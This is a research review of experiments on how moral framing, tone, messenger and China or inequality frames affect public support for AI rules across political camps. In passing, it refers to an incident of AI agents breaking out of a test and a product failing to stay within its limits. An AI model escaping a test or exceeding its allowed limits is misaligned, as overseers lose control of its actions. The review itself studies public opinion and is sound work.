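Castelo and Ward ran a second experiment on 200 conservatives. Half read an article based on fairness and care, and half read one that combined purity, loyalty and tradition and presented technological innovation as the American way. Average support was almost identical (6.26 and 6.23). After exclusions, 188 people remained, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.29 standard deviations. That rules out a large advantage for the second article, but not one of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

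These results are an imperfect guide to AI risk messages. Castelo and Ward tried to reduce conservatives' doubts about AI. A message about AI's risks would agree with those doubts, so it might persuade conservatives whatever moral language it used. Conservatives' doubts may also have changed since 2021, because Democrats are now the more worried party in most polls. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* covers messages opposing surveillance technology and hiring algorithms, but it compares moral messages with nonmoral ones rather than comparing moral foundations.

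### Progressive frames for a mixed audience

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three survey experiments on 7,867 Americans between July 2022 and March 2023, when ChatGPT was new or not yet available. It described them in the May 2026 methods supplement to *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Participants read a short text about AI or went straight to the questions.

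Most of the texts were about biased data. All 12 texts in the second survey mentioned harm to "Black, Brown, and low-income communities", and the three that were explicitly about values appealed to fairness, rights and justice. None appealed to loyalty, authority or sanctity. The survey therefore tested progressive arguments on a sample that was 40% Republican, but it did not test the conservative arguments that a reframing experiment would also need.

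The published effects are all on beliefs about AI. A text comparing AI to an echo of society's biases didn't significantly increase agreement that biased generative AI causes harm. A second version, which added that AI echoes the interests of people in positions of power, raised agreement by 6.5% compared with the control group. This fits the Maryland survey, in which both parties found an argument about companies chasing profit convincing.

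The supplement does not report effects by party. Each text was tested on about 225 people, only around 90 of them Republicans, so the institute could have detected only large effects among Republicans anyway. The supplement also gives no figures for the fairness, rights and justice texts, or for support for policies, although participants were asked about several, including independent audits and a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm.

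The published effects may be partly due to chance. Comparing 12 texts with a control group on five sets of questions gives 60 comparisons, and about three of those would be significant at the 5% level even if no text had any effect.

One of the FrameWorks Institute's recommendations also conflicts with existential risk messages. It advises communicators to describe the people who choose the data, program the system and interpret its results. Two texts that did so reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6%, though only one of these effects was significant at the usual level. Describing these people helps a campaign about bias, because it holds them responsible for what AI does. But a campaign about losing control of AI needs its audience to believe that AI systems could act without people. The two campaigns could therefore undermine each other's arguments even if they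 asked for the same audits.

### Beliefs move further than support for rules

In May 2024, researchers ran an experiment on just over 3,000 Americans, using mock news articles of about 400 words. One article described AI's benefits for health care, work, public safety and education. The other described the harm AI could do in the same areas, for example by leaving students unable to write. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and a control group read nothing else. The table shows the articles' effects compared with the control group, on seven-point scales.

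| Outcome | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have positive effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| It is important for the federal government to regulate AI | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI applications | No significant change | +0.31 |

The article on risks changed beliefs about AI's effects almost four times as much as it changed support for regulation. The article on benefits made people more optimistic but did not significantly reduce their interest in regulation, which is encouraging for advocates of regulation who expect the industry to outspend them.

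The groups may not have been fully comparable, though. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but the control group had no article to read. The final control group had 1,330 people, while the article groups had 877 and 829. If the groups started out equal in size, each article group lost more than a third of its people, and those who remained were probably more patient or more interested in AI, on average, than the control group.

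Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar gap between beliefs and rules. In their preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, some participants read that AI could greatly reduce energy use in buildings. Others read that AI could use as much electricity as whole countries, and that adding AI to every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year.

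Brodeur and colleagues measured most outcomes on a scale from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered people's belief that AI will be good for the environment by 29 points but raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5 points. For the 5-point increase, the researchers reported p = .027 from a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would give about .054, just short of significance.

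Converted to a 100-point scale, the negative text moved beliefs by about 15 points and support for rules by about 3. The best interventions in the climate tournament moved both belief and policy support by 2 or 3 points. Support for rules therefore moved by about the same small amount on both issues, but beliefs about AI seem much easier to change than beliefs about climate change, probably because fewer people have made up their minds about AI.

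One reason may be that support for rules on AI doesn't depend much on how worried people are. In Engagious's first round of focus groups, participants supported safety tests and an off switch whether or not they feared future catastrophes. Someone who already wants AI companies to follow rules can become much more pessimistic about AI without wanting a different policy. A message that alarms people therefore may not win their support for a law.

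Messages changed support for a policy more when they were closely connected to it. The text about energy savings in buildings raised support by 15 points for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling, which was almost exactly what it described. It lowered support for stricter rules by only 4 points, which wasn't significant. Similarly, a story about AI agents that broke out of a test should raise support for an off switch or mandatory testing more than for a treaty, unless the message explains why other countries have to be involved.

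### Extinction, fear and hope

None of the texts discussed so far was mainly about extinction. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) tested a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and could even end humanity. Of the people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message and 59% of those who read a positive sentence. The effect was small, but the single sentence gave readers no reason to believe such a surprising claim.

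In another experiment, researchers showed 1,200 Americans fearful, hopeful or mixed messages about existential and catastrophic risk from AI. All three increased people's sense of the risk, and the fearful message did so the most. All three also increased support for regulating AI, but the hopeful message had the largest effect, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

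This suggests that the best tone depends on the request. Most people in both parties already want safety tests, but they may hesitate because they doubt the government would handle them well. In Engagious's focus groups, conservatives mistrusted bureaucracy and some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules. A hopeful message that explains how a rule would work could address both doubts. A pause is more drastic, and people probably need to be more worried before they accept it.

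These findings are averages for the whole sample. An average 5-point gain could consist of 10 points among Democrats and none among Republicans, a difference that would matter to a campaign. The fearful and hopeful messages also both increased people's stated willingness to look for more information and talk about AI risk, but this doesn't show that they would do either.

### What people do afterwards

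In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recorded whether people took action. They ran their preregistered experiment in the weeks before the 2024 US election with 3,979 Americans, 3,701 Germans and 3,738 Italians. Participants read a statement by a fictional politician, except for the control group, which read no statement.

The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs from automation and AI, along with policies to promote them. The pessimistic statement warned of worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they read it more carefully than most people read political messages.

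Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave reasons. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. The table shows the effects in percentage points compared with the control group, in which 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
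| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gave job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention in general but didn't produce clear support for any one policy. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies. People may have become more interested in policies of all kinds after reading a politician's statement on the subject.

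Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces people's willingness to mobilize. The optimistic and balanced statements did reduce it, but the pessimistic statement, the one most like an AI risk message, did not. Nearly all of the balanced statement's effect came from people who no longer wanted to sign the optimistic petition, so an advocate of regulation who admits that AI has benefits would probably lose little support.

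Of all participants, about 43% said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% signed one on the website. The polling company didn't allow the researchers to put the link next to the question, so participants had to reach the end of the survey first. Even so, stated willingness to act is a poor measure of action, and several of the experiments on moral reframing also relied on it.

About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again and found no differences in policy preferences between the groups. This is good evidence that the full effect didn't last. But with around 750 people per group, the margin of error is about ±5 points, so a third or even half of the pessimistic statement's 6.7-point effect could have remained undetected. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government between the two surveys may also have changed what people wanted from politicians.

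### Left and right

Battiston and colleagues, who are among the few to have compared effects across political groups, found no significant differences by ideology or country. Their sample of 11,418 people allows a better comparison than most studies of moral reframing do, but it still leaves a lot of room for error. If the participants were split evenly between left and right, the difference in the pessimistic statement's effect on the two sides would have a margin of error of about ±5 points, so the statement could have moved one side by 9 points and the other by 4.

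The statements also contained little that would divide the parties. The politician was fictional, and the researchers don't appear to have given him a party. The subject was jobs, which most people in both American parties want the government to protect. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic about the technology, so it persuaded people rather than just reinforcing their views.

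That was in 2024. Trump and Bernie Sanders have since taken opposing positions on limits to AI, so the same statement might divide people more now. An experiment can test the effect of partisanship by varying which party is responsible for the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a preregistered American study, some respondents read that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively and others that Republican candidates had. If Republicans want stricter limits on AI only when Democrats are the culprits, their answers depend more on the party than on the technology.

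The study asked respondents whether they wanted an immediate, temporary ban on building, training and using powerful AI, which is an unusually strict policy. In one group of 1,477 people, who on average liked Republicans much more than Democrats, 41% said yes. The figure includes people who had read about deceptive uses of AI, so it isn't a clean estimate of Republican opinion. But it suggests that a sizable minority of Republican voters favor even a total ban, which few Republican politicians support.

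The national security frame most needs a randomized test of this kind. Change Research gave all the voters it surveyed the same choice between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. Their answers show which side people prefer, but not how support for safety testing changes when an advocate presents it as protection against China. To measure that, researchers would describe the same testing rule to everyone and add the argument about China for a random half.

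### Does the messenger matter?

Brodeur and colleagues attributed each text to a scientist in one version and to a news article in the other. Of the many outcomes they measured, only one differed by source, a preference for refrigerators with AI, and with that many comparisons one such difference is likely due to chance.

This doesn't contradict Hurst and Stern's finding about conservative nonprofits, because scientists and journalists have no declared party. The experiment can't show whether conservatives trusted either source less than liberals did, because its listed measures don't include party or ideology. An advocate probably doesn't need to worry about whether to quote a scientist or a newspaper, but the choice between quoting a Democrat and a Republican may still matter.

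### The missing experiment

To test whether moral reframing helps with AI risk messages, researchers would need to show every message to both conservatives and progressives. They would first ask them how much they support specific rules, such as safety tests before release, legal liability, an off switch, a pause and an international treaty. The pause and the treaty are especially important because most people in both parties already support tests and an off switch. Each question should name a realistic alternative, since support for a ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey depended heavily on the alternative offered.

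Within each camp, the researchers would then assign people at random to one of four groups.

| Group | What people read |
| --- | --- |
| Control | An article on an unrelated subject |
| Plain account | What happened in the Hugging Face incident, and a request for the rules |
| Individualizing text | The same account and request, with an argument about harm to people who had no say in the risk |
| Binding text | The same account and request, with an argument about the duty to protect the country and about what humans have no business creating |

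The plain account is as important as the control group because a new and alarming fact can persuade people without any moral argument. If only the framed texts included the incident, the researchers would mistake the effect of the fact for the effect of the frame. All three texts should also be the same length and call for the same rules. Each should have several versions by different writers, and the researchers should run a pilot study to check that readers recognize the intended frame.

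The participants would answer the questions about rules again right after reading and a month later. At the end of the last survey, the researchers could show everyone the industry's strongest argument and ask the questions a final time. This would show whether any gain survives the opposing argument, without requiring more participants.

If the researchers adjust for participants' earlier answers, about 9,000 participants are enough to detect a match effect of 0.1 standard deviations, measured immediately after reading.

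The follow-up requires a much larger sample because some people won't come back, and the answers of those who do will be less closely related to their first ones a month later. If half of the participants return and the correlation between the first and last answers is 0.7, the experiment needs about 3,200 people in each group in each camp, or about 26,000 in total. Keeping half would take some effort, since Crabtree and colleagues, who tested a chatbot on transgender rights, had 40% of their participants after one week. An experiment designed to detect only match effects of 0.2 or more would need about 6,400 people, but the later tests of moral reframing give little reason to expect effects that large.

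Adding a separate text about competition with China to the full design would require about 6,400 more people. Researchers could also invite participants to sign a real petition, but so few people sign that the result would be informative only for the two camps combined. Detecting an increase in signing from 3% to 4% takes about 5,300 people per group, and each camp would have only 3,200 per group.

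Finding enough conservatives is probably a bigger obstacle than money, since the full design needs about 13,000 of them and online samples often lean left. In Castelo and Ward's first reframing experiment, liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than four to one. Researchers would have to recruit by ideology from the start, as Castelo and Ward did in their second experiment. Brodeur and colleagues paid each participant 75 cents for a short survey. At that rate, payments for both surveys would come to just under $30,000, not counting the platform's fees or the cost of writing and testing the texts.

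## What a message that works in one camp costs in the other

A text written for conservatives will also reach progressives, journalists and opponents of whatever it asks for. An advocate who looks only at the target camp's answers can miss four costs:

- People in the other camp move away from the position.
- People in the target camp accept the position but harden, and then refuse to compromise.
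- The message commits its sender to a policy the sender doesn't want.
- The public comes to identify the issue with one party.

Survey experiments can directly measure lost support in the other camp and hardening. Unwanted commitments and party labels develop later, as opponents and politicians respond, so the evidence on them comes mostly from politics.

### Adding up gains and losses

Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of the public is conservative, and a frame raises support for a law by 6 points among conservatives and lowers it by 2 points among everyone else. The gain among conservatives adds 0.40 × 6 = 2.4 points to overall support, and the loss among everyone else subtracts 0.60 × 2 = 1.2, for a net gain of 1.2 points. If support among everyone else fell by 4 points instead, there would be no net gain.

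The sum changes with who sees the message. The table uses the same invented effects.

| Conservatives who see it | Others who see it | Change in overall support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | All | +1.2 |
| All | A quarter | +2.1 |
| All | None | +2.4 |
| Half | None | +1.2 |
| Half | All | 0 |

A private mailing to half of all conservatives does as much good as a broadcast to the whole country. But the gain disappears if critics share the mailing until everyone else has seen it.

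The sum also leaves out how well a different message would have worked. A plain message that gained 3 points in both camps would add 3 points overall, more than the reframed message adds even when only conservatives see it.

In the experiments on environmental and other political issues, liberals mostly didn't react to messages written for conservatives, though the loyalty text on same-sex marriage was a possible exception. But those experiments were too small to detect a modest loss, and could easily have missed one large enough to cancel half of the gain. Detecting a 2-point drop with 80% power takes about 9,800 people from the other camp in each group, more than any experiment on moral frames has had.

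The 60% who aren't conservative also include moderates, who could move either way. Moderates liked the progressive candidate who talked about family and country, but in the climate experiments by Reinero and colleagues, messages based on a wrong guess about their values backfired.

Overall support can be the wrong measure, because most laws need 60 Senate votes and therefore votes from both parties. In Politico's September poll, 44% of the right and 58% of the left wanted to pause AI development. If a frame raised support by 6 points on the right and lowered it by 2 on the left, support would be 50% on the right and 56% on the left. An advocate who needs Republican senators would probably accept that trade.

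### Persuaded, but less willing to compromise

According to Feinberg and Willer, a reframed message works by leading readers to see the issue as a matter of right and wrong. But people who hold a moral conviction are usually less willing to compromise, so moralization could be both the reason a message persuades and a drawback of using it.

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues tested for this side effect in three experiments on American adults, reported in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (2022). In the first two, participants read a neutral description of a technology and said how much they supported it. The technology was a crime-surveillance system in one experiment and a hiring algorithm in the other. A week later, the control group read the same description again, while the other groups read it with added arguments against the technology and a factual example of its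 disadvantages. The moral arguments were about harm, unfairness or violations of liberty, and the nonmoral ones were about cost and inefficiency. The third experiment used the hiring algorithm again, in a single session.

Participants also rated how closely their position was connected to their core moral beliefs and to their sense of right and wrong. The table shows effects compared with the control group, in standard deviations.

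| | Surveillance (2,151 people) | Hiring (1,590) | Hiring, one session (1,015) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support after moral message | −0.44 (harm), −0.42 (liberty) | −0.44 | −0.78 |
| Support after nonmoral message | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.67 |
| Moral conviction after moral message | +0.24 (harm), +0.16 (liberty) | +0.22 | +0.55 |
| Moral conviction after nonmoral message | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.15 | −0.20 |

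Moral and nonmoral messages turned people against the technology by about the same amount. The moral messages made people base their attitudes more on their sense of right and wrong, and the nonmoral messages made them do so less. The analysis of the surveillance experiment was exploratory, but the researchers preregistered their predictions for the two hiring experiments, and both experiments confirmed them.

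In the third experiment, the researchers also measured willingness to compromise. Participants rated two candidates for mayor who both shared their position on the algorithm, one who would negotiate and one who wouldn't. They then rated two managers who differed in the same way. Finally, they played a game for money with someone who held the opposite view. Each player chose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if their choices matched. The researchers counted a choice as more of a compromise the more of the payoff it gave to the opponent.

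People who read the moral message were 0.22 standard deviations more favorable to the uncompromising candidate than the control group was, and they gave 0.16 standard deviations less to their opponent in the game. The evidence is only moderately strong, because five of the ten comparisons were significant and three of those had p-values between .038 and .049. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the nonmoral message didn't make people more willing to compromise than the control group.

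Exploratory analyses suggest that anger and disgust drive moralization and that thinking about money reduces it. Feinberg and Willer believed their purity text worked through disgust, so it may have increased moralization as a side effect.

The surveillance experiment also tested matching. The researchers expected people whose attitudes rested on harm to respond most to the harm message, and those whose attitudes rested on liberty to respond most to the liberty message. They found no evidence of this, although the sample was large enough to detect a match effect of about 0.18 standard deviations. This adds to the evidence that a good argument persuades most people, but the experiment didn't cover the binding foundations.

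None of the messages was written for one political camp, so these experiments show the effects of moral arguments in general, not the effect of reframing on conservatives. Kodapanakkal and colleagues also point out that people think about such technologies less often than abortion or immigration, so the results may not carry over to more politicized issues.

Whether hardening is bad depends on what the advocate wants. People with moral convictions take part in politics more and are harder to persuade, which helps a movement that needs petition signers who won't be swayed by industry advertising. Hardening is a problem when negotiators have to compromise on a bill. If religious conservatives come to see superhuman AI as blasphemy and progressives come to see it as oppression by corporations, both groups might reject a bill that requires safety tests, because it would let companies that pass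 the tests keep developing the technology.

A nonmoral message would avoid this. An advocate could describe the Hugging Face incident as a product failing to stay within its limits, and argue that testing costs less than cleaning up afterwards. But a nonmoral message about extinction may be impossible, since most readers will see the deaths of billions of people as a moral matter however dry the wording.

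### People who already hold moral views on AI

Some Americans moralize AI without a message prompting them to. In a working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and others analyzed moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that the headlines moralized AI about as much as genetically modified food and vaccines.

They also surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most opponents said they would oppose it whatever its consequences, however little of it there was, and everywhere, which is typical of moral conviction. But when asked why, they typically gave practical reasons. Attitudes toward the different uses were so closely related that one general moral sentiment explained them best.

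The researchers gave some of the same people a task in which using AI could help them, either 75 or 573 days after the survey. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. Because the survey came first, the task is unlikely to have shaped their attitudes, but people who moralize AI may differ in other ways that also make them avoid it.

In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Michael Inzlicht, who supervised her doctorate, stresses that these people are a minority. He takes a side in the debate over AI himself. Introducing another of her essays, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), he calls AI "normal technology", a view that people worried about existential risk reject.

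These findings are awkward for advocates of testing. A testing rule lets a company release its system if it shows that the system is safe, and someone who would oppose AI even if it were safe has little reason to support that. A moral message could therefore win supporters who want a ban and regard testing as a betrayal. And if one moral sentiment does underlie attitudes toward different kinds of AI, a message meant to make people reject superintelligence might also turn them against AI that reads medical scans. Nobody has shown that messages spill over like this, but an experiment could easily include a question about it.

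### The China frame

Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with China, so presenting AI safety as protection against China seems like an obvious choice for a conservative audience. But if staying ahead of China matters most, some of the rules that safety advocates want become harder to defend, even as others become easier.

| Request | If staying ahead of China matters most |
| --- | --- |
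| Export controls on AI chips | Easy to defend, because they slow China down |
| Security tests for dangerous capabilities | Defensible if the tests are quick and keep weapons knowledge from enemies |
| Legal liability | Hard to defend, because lawsuits cost American companies time and money |
| A pause | Very hard to defend, unless China pauses too |
| A binding treaty | Defensible only if the United States can check that China complies |

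Politicians already use the frame in all these directions. *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes Republicans who cite the race to argue for less regulation, faster permits, waivers of environmental rules for mineral refineries, and more coal power for data centers. The White House wrote in its AI plan that to keep its lead, American business "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". Democrats have mostly used the frame to criticize the administration. Representative Gregory Meeks argued that letting China buy certain chips threw away America's advantage, and proposed restricting sales of the most advanced ones. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Mollenkamp that people use the race to "unlock" other policies that need to be evaluated on their own merits.

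An advocate who wants a pause but talks about beating China gives opponents half of their argument. Once conservatives agree that falling behind is the main danger, opponents only have to add that rules slow companies down. In a hypothetical case, the message might raise conservatives' support for security tests by 4 points but lower their support for a pause by 6. Researchers who asked only about tests would conclude that the message had worked.

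The frame may also weaken opposition to data centers. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Mollenkamp that the idea of a race could activate Republicans and make data centers more acceptable to them. He doubted it would be enough, because voters hadn't accepted higher energy prices in exchange for security during the war with Iran.

Few people would believe a message that tried to get around this problem by saying America is far enough ahead in AI to be careful. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats thought the United States had more advanced AI than China, while 30% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats thought China was ahead.

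It is probably better to answer the China objection without building the message on it. Change Research found that majorities across party lines supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. When the choice was between stricter rules and the lead, more Republicans still wanted AI regulation than opposed it. An advocate could tell conservatives that an AI system nobody controls would be no more loyal to Washington than to Beijing. This uses their concern about China without implying that the faster country wins. It is also compatible with supporting a treaty, as did most of the conservative men who worried about China in Engagious's groups. Researchers don't seem to have tested this message in a randomized experiment.

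### Environmental and inequality frames on the right

Messages for progressives have the same problem in reverse. AI's electricity and water use and its effects on inequality are natural topics for a progressive audience, but many conservatives associate them with progressives.

Campaigners may not need to risk losing conservatives with an environmental message about data centers, because a message about electricity bills could reach the same progressives. Cassino told Mollenkamp that data centers would traditionally divide voters who want economic development from voters who want to protect nature, but that rising energy prices have angered people in both parties. He was giving his judgment as a pollster, not reporting an experiment.

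Both versions have the same weakness for anyone worried about losing control of AI. A company could answer the complaint by building its own solar plant or paying its neighbors' electricity bills, and still go on training more powerful systems. Inequality frames have a similar gap. If the injustice is that only the rich benefit from AI, one remedy is to give everybody access to it sooner, which is close to what the industry wants. Another is to tax the companies and share the money, but neither remedy makes AI safer.

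It is less clear how much inequality frames hurt a message on the right. In the Maryland survey, Republicans and Democrats responded about equally well to the argument that AI treats some groups worse than others. But the same argument has caused trouble among lawmakers.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022, including an Idaho law on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it wasn't. Some lawmakers and a defense lawyers' representative objected that the bias was speculative or didn't exist. The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, saying that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The legislature replaced the proof requirement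 with public access to the data and passed the bill unanimously.

In Colorado, by contrast, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing kept its focus on racial discrimination. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. Ten insurance associations were among those that opposed it or asked for radical changes. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

The public's answers and the lawmakers' votes needn't conflict. Survey respondents judged only the argument, while lawmakers also saw which groups were on each side and knew how their party had voted on racial issues before. An inequality frame may therefore lose little support among conservative voters who read it on its own, but much more in a legislature.

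### "Regulation" against specific rules

Conservatives in Engagious's groups preferred specific rules to "more regulation". An advocate could easily conclude that the word "regulation" is the problem and drop it from messages to conservatives.

The legislators' answers suggest a narrower problem. In the survey, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Republicans were also about as willing as Democrats to require risk assessments for certain products. The parties differed on the government's role. Republicans were about 31 points less supportive of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Formal regulation was the preference of 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, while most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

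These figures come from about 2% of the 7,355 legislators the researchers emailed, and only around 40 of those who answered were Democrats. The margin of error for a difference between the parties is about 18 points, so there could be a sizable gap even where the survey found "no significant difference". The survey also predates ChatGPT.

If these answers are a good guide, changing the word will not be enough. A conservative who distrusts bureaucrats will want to know who runs the tests and how large the agency will be, whatever wording the message uses. Specific rules help because they settle some of these questions.

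Leaving out enforcement to please conservatives draws criticism from the left. A 2019 Illinois law, passed with support from both parties, required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their interview videos and to get their consent. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, warned that notification alone might fail to prevent discrimination while giving employers cover to use the technology. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The amendment had no penalties, but a small group of Republicans still voted against it.

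Jacobson and colleagues call the earlier kind of agreement a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have supported notification because it was mild and implicitly approved the use of AI, while Democrats may have supported it because it was all they could get or a first step. If a message presents a mild rule to conservatives as the final step and to progressives as the first, the two groups will disagree over the next bill.

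### Do separate messages hasten the split?

Americans haven't fully divided over AI rules. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 24% said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, the largest such share among eight policy areas. But *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Borwein, Magistro and colleagues found that people's beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides, which politicians could exploit.

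If AI safety became one party's cause, it could lose far more support than any message gains. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it becomes a Democratic cause, and support falls by 20 points among the 40% who are conservative and rises by 5 points among everyone else. Overall support drops by 8 − 3 = 5 points. The frame that gained 1.2 points would then reduce expected support if it raised the chance of such a split by more than 24 percentage points. No single campaign is likely to have that much influence, because party leaders reach many more people. Vice President JD Vance opened his speech at the 2025 AI summit in Paris by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, which probably did more to give the issue a party label than any advocacy group could have.

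Separate messages could still contribute to partisan division. Jacobson and colleagues found that state lawmakers cooperated while AI was a new problem that neither party had claimed, and divided when someone connected it to a subject the parties already fought over. A campaign that tells conservatives about China and progressives about racial justice makes two such connections. Lawmakers who hear about different problems are also likely to write different bills.

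The largest partisan gaps between legislators in the survey were over policing and war. Among Democrats, 65% thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29% of Republicans. For police use of AI, the figures were 51% and 18%. Military themes are therefore a risky way to reach conservatives, because Republican lawmakers were likely to see a powerful military technology as something to build.

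There is also evidence against the worry. The 99–1 Senate vote on state AI laws united people with quite different reasons. But a single shared message can also require compromise. Idaho's lawmakers agreed unanimously only after the sponsors dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias, which for some supporters had been the point of the bill.

The strongest case for a shared message is another Colorado law. In 2022, a year after the party-line vote on insurance, the legislature paused new purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools. The rule was strict but won some Republican votes, including those of outspoken opponents of the insurance bill. Supporters discussed racial discrimination as one of several problems, connected policing with schools, and had all six academic witnesses on their side. The industry was less organized than the insurers had been,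 with only two witnesses against the bill. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for placing a new issue in whichever policy area offers the least resistance, an approach that, unlike moral reframing, gives everyone the same frame.

The researchers didn't study tailored messages, and four laws can't show what caused the split. They also looked only at bills that passed, which leaves out those that partisanship killed. But in these four cases, the topic seems to have mattered more than the moral foundation. Debates that invoked fairness divided the parties when they brought in an old fight about race, but not otherwise. An advocate could probably speak to conservatives about the duty to protect children and to progressives about harm to children without dividing anyone, because the subject isn't tied to either party.

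### Is tailoring insincere?

Critics of moral reframing can object that it is a polite form of deceit. A progressive who wouldn't mention tradition among other progressives, but praises it to win over conservatives, is pretending to share their values. On this view, the audience is entitled to the speaker's real reasons, and a speaker who hides them is managing listeners instead of reasoning with them. Some liberals in Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's workshop experiment felt this way and refused to use the conservative message.

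The usual reply is that people can have several good reasons for the same conclusion, and that choosing the one most relevant to a listener is ordinary courtesy. A doctor may tell one patient to stop smoking for her children's sake and another to stop for the sake of his running times. Both reasons are true, so the doctor deceives neither patient. An advocate who fears losing control of AI can honestly tell a conservative that losing control would threaten the country and a progressive that it would harm people who had no say, because it would do both.

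The philosopher John Rawls allowed speakers to argue from beliefs they don't share, which he called reasoning from conjecture, as long as they openly say that they don't hold those beliefs. An atheist could tell a church group, without deceiving anyone, "I'm not religious, but if you believe that God made humans in his image, here is why this should worry you." If reframing works partly by making readers think the speaker is one of them, this disclosure may weaken the message by removing the effect that critics object to.

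The reply doesn't cover tailoring in which the advocate thinks the argument is false, tells the camps different facts, or asks them for different things. An advocate who privately wants an international pause but tells conservatives that safety rules will help America win the race is doing something worse than choosing an emphasis, because the listeners would be supporting a policy that the advocate hopes to replace. A reasonable test is whether the advocate could publish both messages side by side, under the same name, without embarrassment. The test is also practical, since opponents may well publish them that way.

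Advocates can also avoid pretending to hold a value by asking someone who does hold it to speak. Hurst and Stern's results suggest that this would also work better. But advocates then lose control over what the speaker asks for. The Christian ministers who wrote to the White House were well placed to reach conservatives, but they didn't want AI to slow down.
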